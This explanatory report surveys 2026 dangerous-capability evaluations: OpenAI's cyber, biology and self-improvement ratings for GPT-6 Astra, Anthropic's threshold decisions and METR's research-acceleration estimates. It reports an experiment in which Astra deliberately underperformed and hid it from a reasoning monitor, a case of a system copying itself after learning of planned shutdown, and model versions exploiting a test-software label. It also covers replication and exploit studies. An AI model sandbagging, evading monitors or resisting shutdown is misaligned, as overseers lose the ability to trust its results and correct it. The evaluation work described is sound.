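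Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code), even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. This is the least informative of Astra's scores, because the flaws were already public and OpenAI thought the model might have learned about some of them in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

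OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5 percent of the time. Part of the drop probably comes from the scoring, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress and pools five attempts. The new test still separates models far better. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September and treated as High, scored 82 percent on ExploitBench but only 5.5 percent on the new test. Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws during the new test.

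Another test had 22 targets in software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra broke into ten of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. OpenAI noted that its own security also relies on further layers of protection around this software. Astra's advantage was greatest where a model could not rely on published work. Its lead was smaller on a test of finding known flaws in browser engines, where it scored 85 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.

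The most direct evidence comes from long laboratory runs against real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it use up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra first broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its work to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate run, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find new flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain higher privileges. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the product names.

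This evidence is much stronger than what OpenAI had for GPT-5.3-Codex in February. It is weakest on the word "many" in the definition, because OpenAI described two successful expert-supervised attacks and gave no success rate for such runs. People also had to point out that the first browser was not the real release. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests.

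The threshold is meant to put safeguards in place before anyone causes severe harm, and there is little reason to wait for more examples once a model can take over a current browser in under two days, though a stricter company might have kept the wording at "cannot rule out". Later evidence also supports the rating. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, defeated the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

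The rating describes what the model can do without restrictions, but most customers cannot use all of that ability. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 percent of the tasks in which OpenAI asked it to write a demonstration attack. With the access given to approved defenders, who need such demonstrations to check whether a flaw is dangerous, it completed 92 percent.

### Biology on the same card

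OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology, again as a precaution. More than thirteen months after releasing ChatGPT agent, it wrote that further laboratory studies might still change this conclusion. In cyber, its assessment had gone from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 26 days.

One reason for the difference is that OpenAI could let Astra attack a real browser in a closed laboratory and see whether it succeeded. The biology rating still depended mostly on written questions, and even those results were mixed. Astra passed OpenAI's marks on three of four tests related to helping novices. It scored 56 percent on virology troubleshooting, where the mark was 31 percent, and 48 percent on unpublished laboratory procedures, where the mark was 36.4 percent.

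Astra's third pass depends on OpenAI counting refusals as correct answers, in case the model knew the answer and withheld it. Astra answered 63 percent of the questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge correctly, below the mark of 80, but counting refusals raised its score to 90. On the fourth test, about errors in published procedures, Astra scored 41 percent, or 45 with refusals counted, against a mark of 54. The 41 percent score is still just below the median expert's, as were the scores of OpenAI's models in 2025.

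A model reaches the Critical threshold in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or can complete the whole process of engineering one without human involvement. OpenAI expects coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens to be among the main obstacles, so it tests whether models can predict how biological parts will behave. It ran four such tests on Astra, three of them new, and the model crossed none of the tests' thresholds.

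| What the model had to predict | Critical line | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect the working of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| How readily bat coronaviruses enter mammalian cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| How a virus of bacteria and a ring of DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 |

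The four measures use different scales, so their scores cannot be compared with each other. The three new tests use unpublished experimental results, which makes it hard for a model to succeed with memorized answers.

### How OpenAI drew the biology lines

OpenAI based the marks for High on how well biologists answered the questions, using either its own tests or published results. It usually set the mark at the level the best fifth of them achieved.

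The Critical lines are closer to informed guesses. For the virus shells, OpenAI chose 0.600 on the advice of experts inside and outside the company. A simple prediction from a freely available protein model scores 0.288. OpenAI set the other three lines after several rounds of internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the evolution test, it also used a statistical baseline based on which mutations had recurred in other runs of the experiment. The company called all four lines preliminary, said setting the three new ones was difficult, and expected to change both the methods and the lines.

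A score of 0.528 therefore doesn't mean that Astra was 88 percent of the way to helping create a new pathogen. The tests also measure the danger only indirectly. The coronavirus experiment used existing viral proteins and harmless stand-in viruses that could not reproduce, and the viruses in the evolution test infect only bacteria. A model could pass all four tests and still be unable to design a weapon, or fail them and be dangerous in a way that OpenAI had not thought to test.

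Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable than comparing it with OpenAI's thresholds, because the result does not depend on where OpenAI set them. Astra did somewhat better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the human protein test, about the same on two others and worse on the fourth. GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model, slightly outscored Astra on virus shells and coronaviruses. Between the same two generations, the number of sandbox targets that OpenAI's best model could break into rose from one to ten. These results show a large advance in cyber and little change in the hardest parts of biology.

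That reading depends on the model having tried to do well. In a separate experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 percent. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide that it was doing this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that was secretly trying to underperform.

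Astra was following instructions in that experiment, so the result isn't evidence that it held back on the biology tests. But it does make conclusions drawn from low scores less secure. The cyber finding doesn't have this problem, because it rests on a successful browser break-in, which underperforming could not produce.

Older tests show how easily a biology score can mislead. In one, Astra received five candidate proteins and had to find the one that would bind to a target. OpenAI had set the threshold at 30 percent, and Astra scored zero. Choosing at random would be right about a fifth of the time, so the score may reflect how Astra answered more than what it knew. Some unfinished versions of the model also worked out from a label left in the test software that only one answer was correct.

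In the other test, AI models designed DNA sequences, and a computer model scored them. OpenAI worried that a better score might mean only that the AI had learned to copy the scoring model's mistakes. OpenAI retired both tests.

OpenAI has also started to prepare for a model that reaches the Critical level in biology. It is working on four detailed attack scenarios and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to discuss likely obstacles and possible safeguards.

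### Anthropic's judgments on novel weapons

CB-2 is Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level in biology. In June 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, though the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the day OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical in cyber, and about Mythos 5.2 in November.

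The two companies reached the same answer using different tests, which is somewhat reassuring. Anthropic relied more on specialists who worked with the model and rated its help. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the newest model but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic's wording in June suggests that the margin was already hard to measure.

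The finding that cyber reached the upper tier before biology comes from OpenAI alone, because neither Anthropic nor Google has an upper tier for cyber, though Anthropic's results are consistent with biology not having reached the upper tier by then.

### GPT-6.2 and the rest of November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. OpenAI rated both models Critical in cyber and High in biology. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

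| Date (2026) | Model | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | No formal threshold | CB-2 not crossed |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | No formal threshold | CB-2 not crossed |
| 1 to 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | High |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | High | High |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | No formal threshold | CB-2 not crossed |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High |

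The change in Sol's rating matters more than Astra's second Critical rating because it means upper-tier cyber ability had spread beyond OpenAI's flagship within a single season. In September, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol as a cheaper alternative to Astra and found that it was not clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol in cyber. Eight weeks later, the next version of Sol was rated Critical.

Biology again changed little. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models did slightly worse on the tests for High and made small net progress on those for Critical. Mowshowitz doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating but was not confident, partly because a model might recognise a test and hold back. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also found no distinct step change.

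*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several exploratory tests that OpenAI added, which come closer to the work of a research scientist. In one, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis; the test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. In another, the model has to invent methods for predicting biological data, which are graded separately for originality and accuracy. In a third, the research company Sequitur measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone, using harmless organisms. These tests address creativity and automation, two obstacles that the four prediction tests largely miss.

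A week after the release, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that usually requires specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets tested. About 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

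Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates, so the general-purpose model did not do everything itself. Drug researchers also routinely design binding proteins, which is a long way from creating a pathogen. Still, OpenAI had used protein binding as a stand-in for dangerous design skills until September, when Astra scored zero on it. The contrast suggests that prediction tests may understate what a model can achieve with good tools and laboratory feedback. This is a reason to trust the negative finding in biology less than the positive one in cyber, though it does not show that OpenAI should have rated GPT-6.2 Critical.

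### What attackers were doing

The attacks investigators saw that autumn were less advanced than those the Critical threshold describes. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the methods were familiar but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

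This looks more like the danger OpenAI's High level was written for, where automation lets attackers do more of what they already know how to do. OpenAI can restrict who uses Astra's most advanced cyber functions, but not who uses open models, which anyone can download and run. The first large rise in AI-assisted attacks therefore came while the most capable models were under their tightest controls.

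On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*).

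## Autonomous replication and AI research, 2023 to 2026: the thresholds that lagged

Researchers were already testing models for autonomy in 2023, but developers took longer to report that a model had reached a lower-tier threshold there than in biology or cyber. OpenAI treated a model as High in biology in July 2025 and in cyber in February 2026, but did not release one that met High in AI self-improvement until 17 November 2026. By then developers' concerns had changed. The early tests examined whether a model could survive outside its developer's control, while the later ones mostly measured how much models were speeding up AI research.

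### Three tests of replication

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, published its first set of replication tests in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) listed four things a model would have to do to replicate: make money, buy computing power, install its own weights and supporting software on new machines, and change its approach when a plan failed. The tests did not require the model to steal its weights from the developer, because METR wanted to know how dangerous a model would be if its weights had already leaked.

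The researchers built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. The simplest was to find a password in a set of files. Harder ones included setting up a language model on a rented server and using a phishing email to get the university login of a student who had agreed to take part. The tasks were meant to be easier than real replication, so a model that could replicate should have passed most or all of them, but a model that passed might still have been unable to replicate.

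The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing task, one GPT-4 agent drafted a plausible invitation from Harvard, but it had researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the target. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate. They were much less sure about the next generation of models, and warned that better supporting software or further training could also make existing models more capable.

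RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of the developer's systems, running on new computers, and staying there. With ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, concluded that models could already set up cloud servers, write code that spreads itself, and copy out their own weights where security was simple.

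Testing each stage separately shows where a model is weak, but it can make replication look closer than it is. A model with an 80 percent chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four only 41 percent of the time. A model trying to escape might also not get ten attempts, since a failed one could alert the developer.

In March 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made the much bolder claim that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could already copy themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). Each system had to log in to a target machine, transfer its code and weights, install and start the model, and start the software that let the copy receive instructions. The copy had to keep working even if the original stopped.

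Each system had ten attempts to replicate itself. The success rate rose from 10 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model, which could run on a personal computer, to 70 percent for a 123-billion-parameter model. The researchers mainly chose models whose weights anyone could download, because a copy of a closed model's software would still depend on the developer's server. Even the best of these models ranked well below OpenAI's o1 on many public leaderboards. OpenAI and Google had tested stronger models and found little risk of replication.

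| Test | Steps it covered | What it left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 | Samples of the whole process, including web accounts, payments, servers and deception | Stealing the weights; doing everything in one run | Agents completed only the easiest tasks |
| RepliBench, 2025 | Resources, weights, new computers and persistence, each tested separately | Joining the stages together | Claude 3.7 Sonnet above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks |
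| Fudan University, 2025 | Copying to an available machine and starting the copy, in one run | Earning money, breaking into a defended machine, evading pursuit | 11 of 32 systems succeeded |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because "replication" meant something different in each test. The Fudan systems had access to their own weights and to a target machine they were allowed to use. They did not have to earn money, deceive a hosting company or hide from anyone, so most of the work was system administration. METR's agents also had to deal with websites and people, and they often failed at basic tasks such as opening an online account.

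The software around the models also differed. Pan and colleagues told their systems to note what they still lacked and to plan three steps ahead at every turn. They also complained that OpenAI and Google had not published enough about their own set-ups for others to reproduce the results. The Fudan experiment is good evidence that some models could carry out the copying step by early 2025, but weak evidence that a model could keep running in the outside world or that a closed model could obtain its own weights.

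*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* closed part of this gap in 2026 by testing whether models could, in a single run, break into a machine and copy themselves onto it. It also distinguished whether a model can replicate from whether it would try. Pan and colleagues had reported cases in which a system working on an unrelated task noticed that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an update of Shanghai AI Laboratory's earlier report, added a test for this behavior, in which an automated process keeps scaling down the services that an agent is running.

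### From replication to AI research

Meanwhile, developers had stopped using replication as a formal threshold. OpenAI's 2023 framework listed self-replication among its Critical risks, and Google's first framework in 2024 had a critical level for autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI moved replication to a list of dangers that need more research but kept AI self-improvement as a category it tracks. Google and Anthropic now have thresholds for AI research but none for replication alone.

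The change makes sense given why replication seemed dangerous. Copying does no harm by itself, but in 2023 Kinniment and colleagues worried that copies running for years might earn money, improve themselves and perhaps train more advanced successors. A model that automates AI research could do the last two inside its developer's data centre, with the staff's approval.

Models are also likely to automate AI research before they can replicate autonomously. Companies are deliberately training them to write code and run experiments, while there is little demand for models that can escape. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal without any model crossing a replication threshold. The older concern about replication remains, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

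Research automation is much harder to test than replication. Evaluators can check whether a copy of a model runs, but nobody can directly observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI. Developers have relied on how well models do on sets of tasks, what staff say about their own productivity, and estimates of how quickly the company's models are improving.

### How METR measures time horizons

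The best-known task-based measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), arguing that agents often had the skills for each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together.

METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the times for some of the others. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time:

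chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β describes how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β) (METR, 2026). For 80 percent, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent would have a three-hour horizon at 80 percent.

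METR estimates an error range by repeatedly drawing random samples from its own results and refitting the curve. The ranges are wide for strong models because few tasks are long enough to challenge those models. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

By METR's estimates, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 4 hours 49 minutes that November, with a 95 percent range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had.

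METR added much longer tasks for its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The earlier ranges were wide, so "about a week" is a rough figure.

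A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a person does in 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, unlike most real work.

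This matters for AI research, where someone has to decide what is worth trying. METR's November update included tasks that require this judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon is therefore strong evidence that a model can do research engineering, but not that it can choose a good research question.

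### Anthropic's determinations, from Opus 4 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic did not declare that any model had crossed its AI research threshold between May and November 2025. The concern it raised about Claude Opus 4 was about weapons. By the time it released Opus 4.5 in November, however, the evidence that its models were below the AI research threshold was getting weaker. Hjalmar Wijk, who had worked on METR's 2023 replication tests, pointed out that by Anthropic's own account, all its AI research tests were close to saturation. The LessWrong user wunan reposted Wijk's comments.

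Anthropic employees who used Opus 4.5 heavily estimated that it multiplied their productivity by a median of two and a mean of more than three. Wijk suspected these figures were too high, but still thought Anthropic had given very little evidence against an imminent acceleration of AI research.

In February 2026 Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold either, but admitted that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out. METR (2026) reviewed the accompanying risk report in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. One of its main objections was to the staff survey, which had a small sample, coarse questions and unhelpful framing. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it replaced researchers.

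METR (2026) reported a survey of its own and noted that people in its earlier research had overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. That gave METR good reason to distrust surveys, but it still considers them useful because they are cheap and a company can easily survey staff who use its unreleased models.

Experiments avoid this problem but have others. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later models, returning programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits 4 percent less, though both error ranges included no effect. METR thought the true benefit could be much larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were often missing from the experiment.

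| Evidence | What it compares | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff on Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Heavy users' own view of their productivity | Median 2 times, mean over 3 |
| METR's experiment with late-2025 models | Time spent on tasks with and without AI | 18% less time for returning programmers, 4% less for new ones |
| Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code, July 2026 | Researchers' output with and without coding agents | Over 2 times |
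| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Rate at which Anthropic's models improve, before and after October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| METR's pilot, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 on one task | 1.8 times |
| Anthropic staff in autumn 2026, reported by Cotra | Staff's own view of their output with internal models | About 12 times |

The third estimate starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Research output need not have risen as much as code output. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. The result is too high if the agents write longer or worse code. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

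METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), is cleaner but much narrower. People had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot compared a later model with an earlier one on a single engineering problem, so it doesn't show the gain over working without AI.

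Anthropic had revised the threshold by the time it published another risk report in August 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic nevertheless judged on 1 September that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold.

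### METR's inside assessment

METR's fullest evidence came from an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

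METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

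METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) pointed out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

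Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

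### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

The assessment appeared on 5 November. That same week, Anthropic wrote in documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quoted the statement and argued that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

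Cotra summarises the threshold as two conditions. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, or Anthropic must expect it to become so. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, is the cause. Cotra thought METR's estimates seemed to satisfy both conditions.

Cotra also worked out what a doubling would imply for individual researchers. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

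Better methods in turn depend on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the boost to labour has to be the square of the improvement in methods, or about four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which brought Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

That is close to the figure of roughly 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported informally, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks. Cotra began by assuming that AI had doubled the pace of progress, so the calculation can't confirm that it did. The staff figure is the kind of self-report that METR has repeatedly found unreliable.

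Days later Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered Autonomy Threat Model 2, its category for risks from automated AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively accepted Anthropic's view that the risk of misaligned behaviour was low. But he rejected the decision on automated research, under a heading that accused the company of gaslighting its readers. He cited METR's estimate of 1.9 times, published only days earlier, and the possibility that the true figure was as high as three. Anthropic is not known to have replied.

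Mowshowitz is right that the evidence no longer supports a confident "no". The estimate is 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 that includes the threshold of two, and Anthropic had just told investors that it might be about to cross that threshold. The evidence doesn't clearly support a "yes" either, because the central estimate is slightly below the threshold and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. "Cannot rule out", the standard Anthropic had used for Opus 4 in biology, would have described the position better.

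### OpenAI's tests for Astra

OpenAI sets its High level lower. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all fell short of this level.

The company used five tests that it had introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol because its older ones were becoming less useful. Models had nearly reached the maximum score on one of the older tests, and another turned out to contain problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions.

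| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an open model with five hours and one graphics chip |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Compete on 72 machine-learning problems |

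The debugging test comes closest to OpenAI's daily work. Each of its 41 bugs had taken experienced researchers hours or days to resolve. OpenAI expected this skill to improve early, because debugging requires searching through a lot of information but not building anything new. Astra scored 78.05 percent, the equivalent of resolving 32 bugs. This score was meaningfully higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's but below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High.

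NanoGPT, another of the tests, scores a model by the share of the original training time it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38 percent. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, but OpenAI cautioned that tuning a small training run does not demonstrate the ability to design and operate one at the frontier, where mistakes are far more expensive and much less is known in advance.

PostTrainBench Lite gives a model no credit for leaving the open model unchanged, and full credit for matching the version that the open model's developer trained to follow instructions. A second AI model checks for cheating, such as training on the test answers, and gives any attempt that cheated a zero. Like NanoGPT, this test rewards using known methods skillfully more than discovering new ones.

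In November, ten weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement, but not Critical. OpenAI's models had probably been approaching the High threshold for some time, since the two ratings were close together and Astra had already fixed most of the bugs in September.

### Engineering and invention

Newsroom America reported that the models failed to design useful tests for METR. Designing such tests is a kind of AI research, so the failure shows that the models still lacked some of the ability this research requires. One task can't establish how they would do across the whole field, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that they could replace researchers.

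It is easier to reconcile with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Much of AI research is engineering, and people who can run and debug experiments faster can test more of their own ideas. A company's research could therefore speed up a great deal while its staff still supplied most of the important ideas. Anthropic could meet its threshold for the pace of progress this way, even if no model could do original research on its own.

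Models also fell short on ordinary office work. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated High in AI self-improvement.

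## Where independent evaluators agreed with developers and where they did not

Outside evaluators did not always agree with developers about when models reached thresholds. In cyber, the security company Irregular's tests of Astra fit a slightly later date than September 2026 for OpenAI's Critical rating. In AI research, METR thought Anthropic's models might have reached an early warning level by mid-July, though Anthropic has not announced that any model has. In biology, outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its newest models had not reached the upper threshold. But Anthropic had reworded that threshold, and the models might have met the earlier version.

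### Cyber

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80 percent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

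The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Its weakness is that only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not find the model's limit. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do.

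AISI cautioned that the trend does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. But the trend supports OpenAI's impression that cyber skills were improving quickly before the company's first High rating in February 2026.

AISI's simulated attacks come closer to what the thresholds describe. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step corporate attack, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It averaged 22 steps across its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

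AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulated attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also finished a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed, in three of ten. Versions of a model with the same name can therefore differ in ability, and an evaluator who tests an early one may conclude that a capability arrived later than it did. By AISI's later count, GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in three of ten attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview.

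These results would support a lower-tier cyber rating for Mythos Preview in April, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the company's August 2026 risk report as covering autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.5 in both cyber and biology, according to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of OpenAI's framework. AISI and Irregular also tested the model's cyber skills. None of the three decides whether a model has crossed one of OpenAI's thresholds.

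### Irregular's results and OpenAI's browser attack

Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges that involve finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that Astra solved 86 of them and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One would let a person without a login read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the Elite category.

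Astra also solved nine of ten long attack challenges at least once, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of shorter challenges, it succeeded every time at exploiting flaws and attacking simulated networks, but only 52 percent of the time at evading detection. That weakness would matter more against a real organisation with people watching its network.

OpenAI's own experts, by contrast, saw Astra produce working attacks on a current browser and a hardened operating system. Both results can be true, partly because the test conditions were so different. OpenAI gave Astra web access, its highest reasoning setting and dozens of subordinate agents, while Irregular ran its tests without public internet access.

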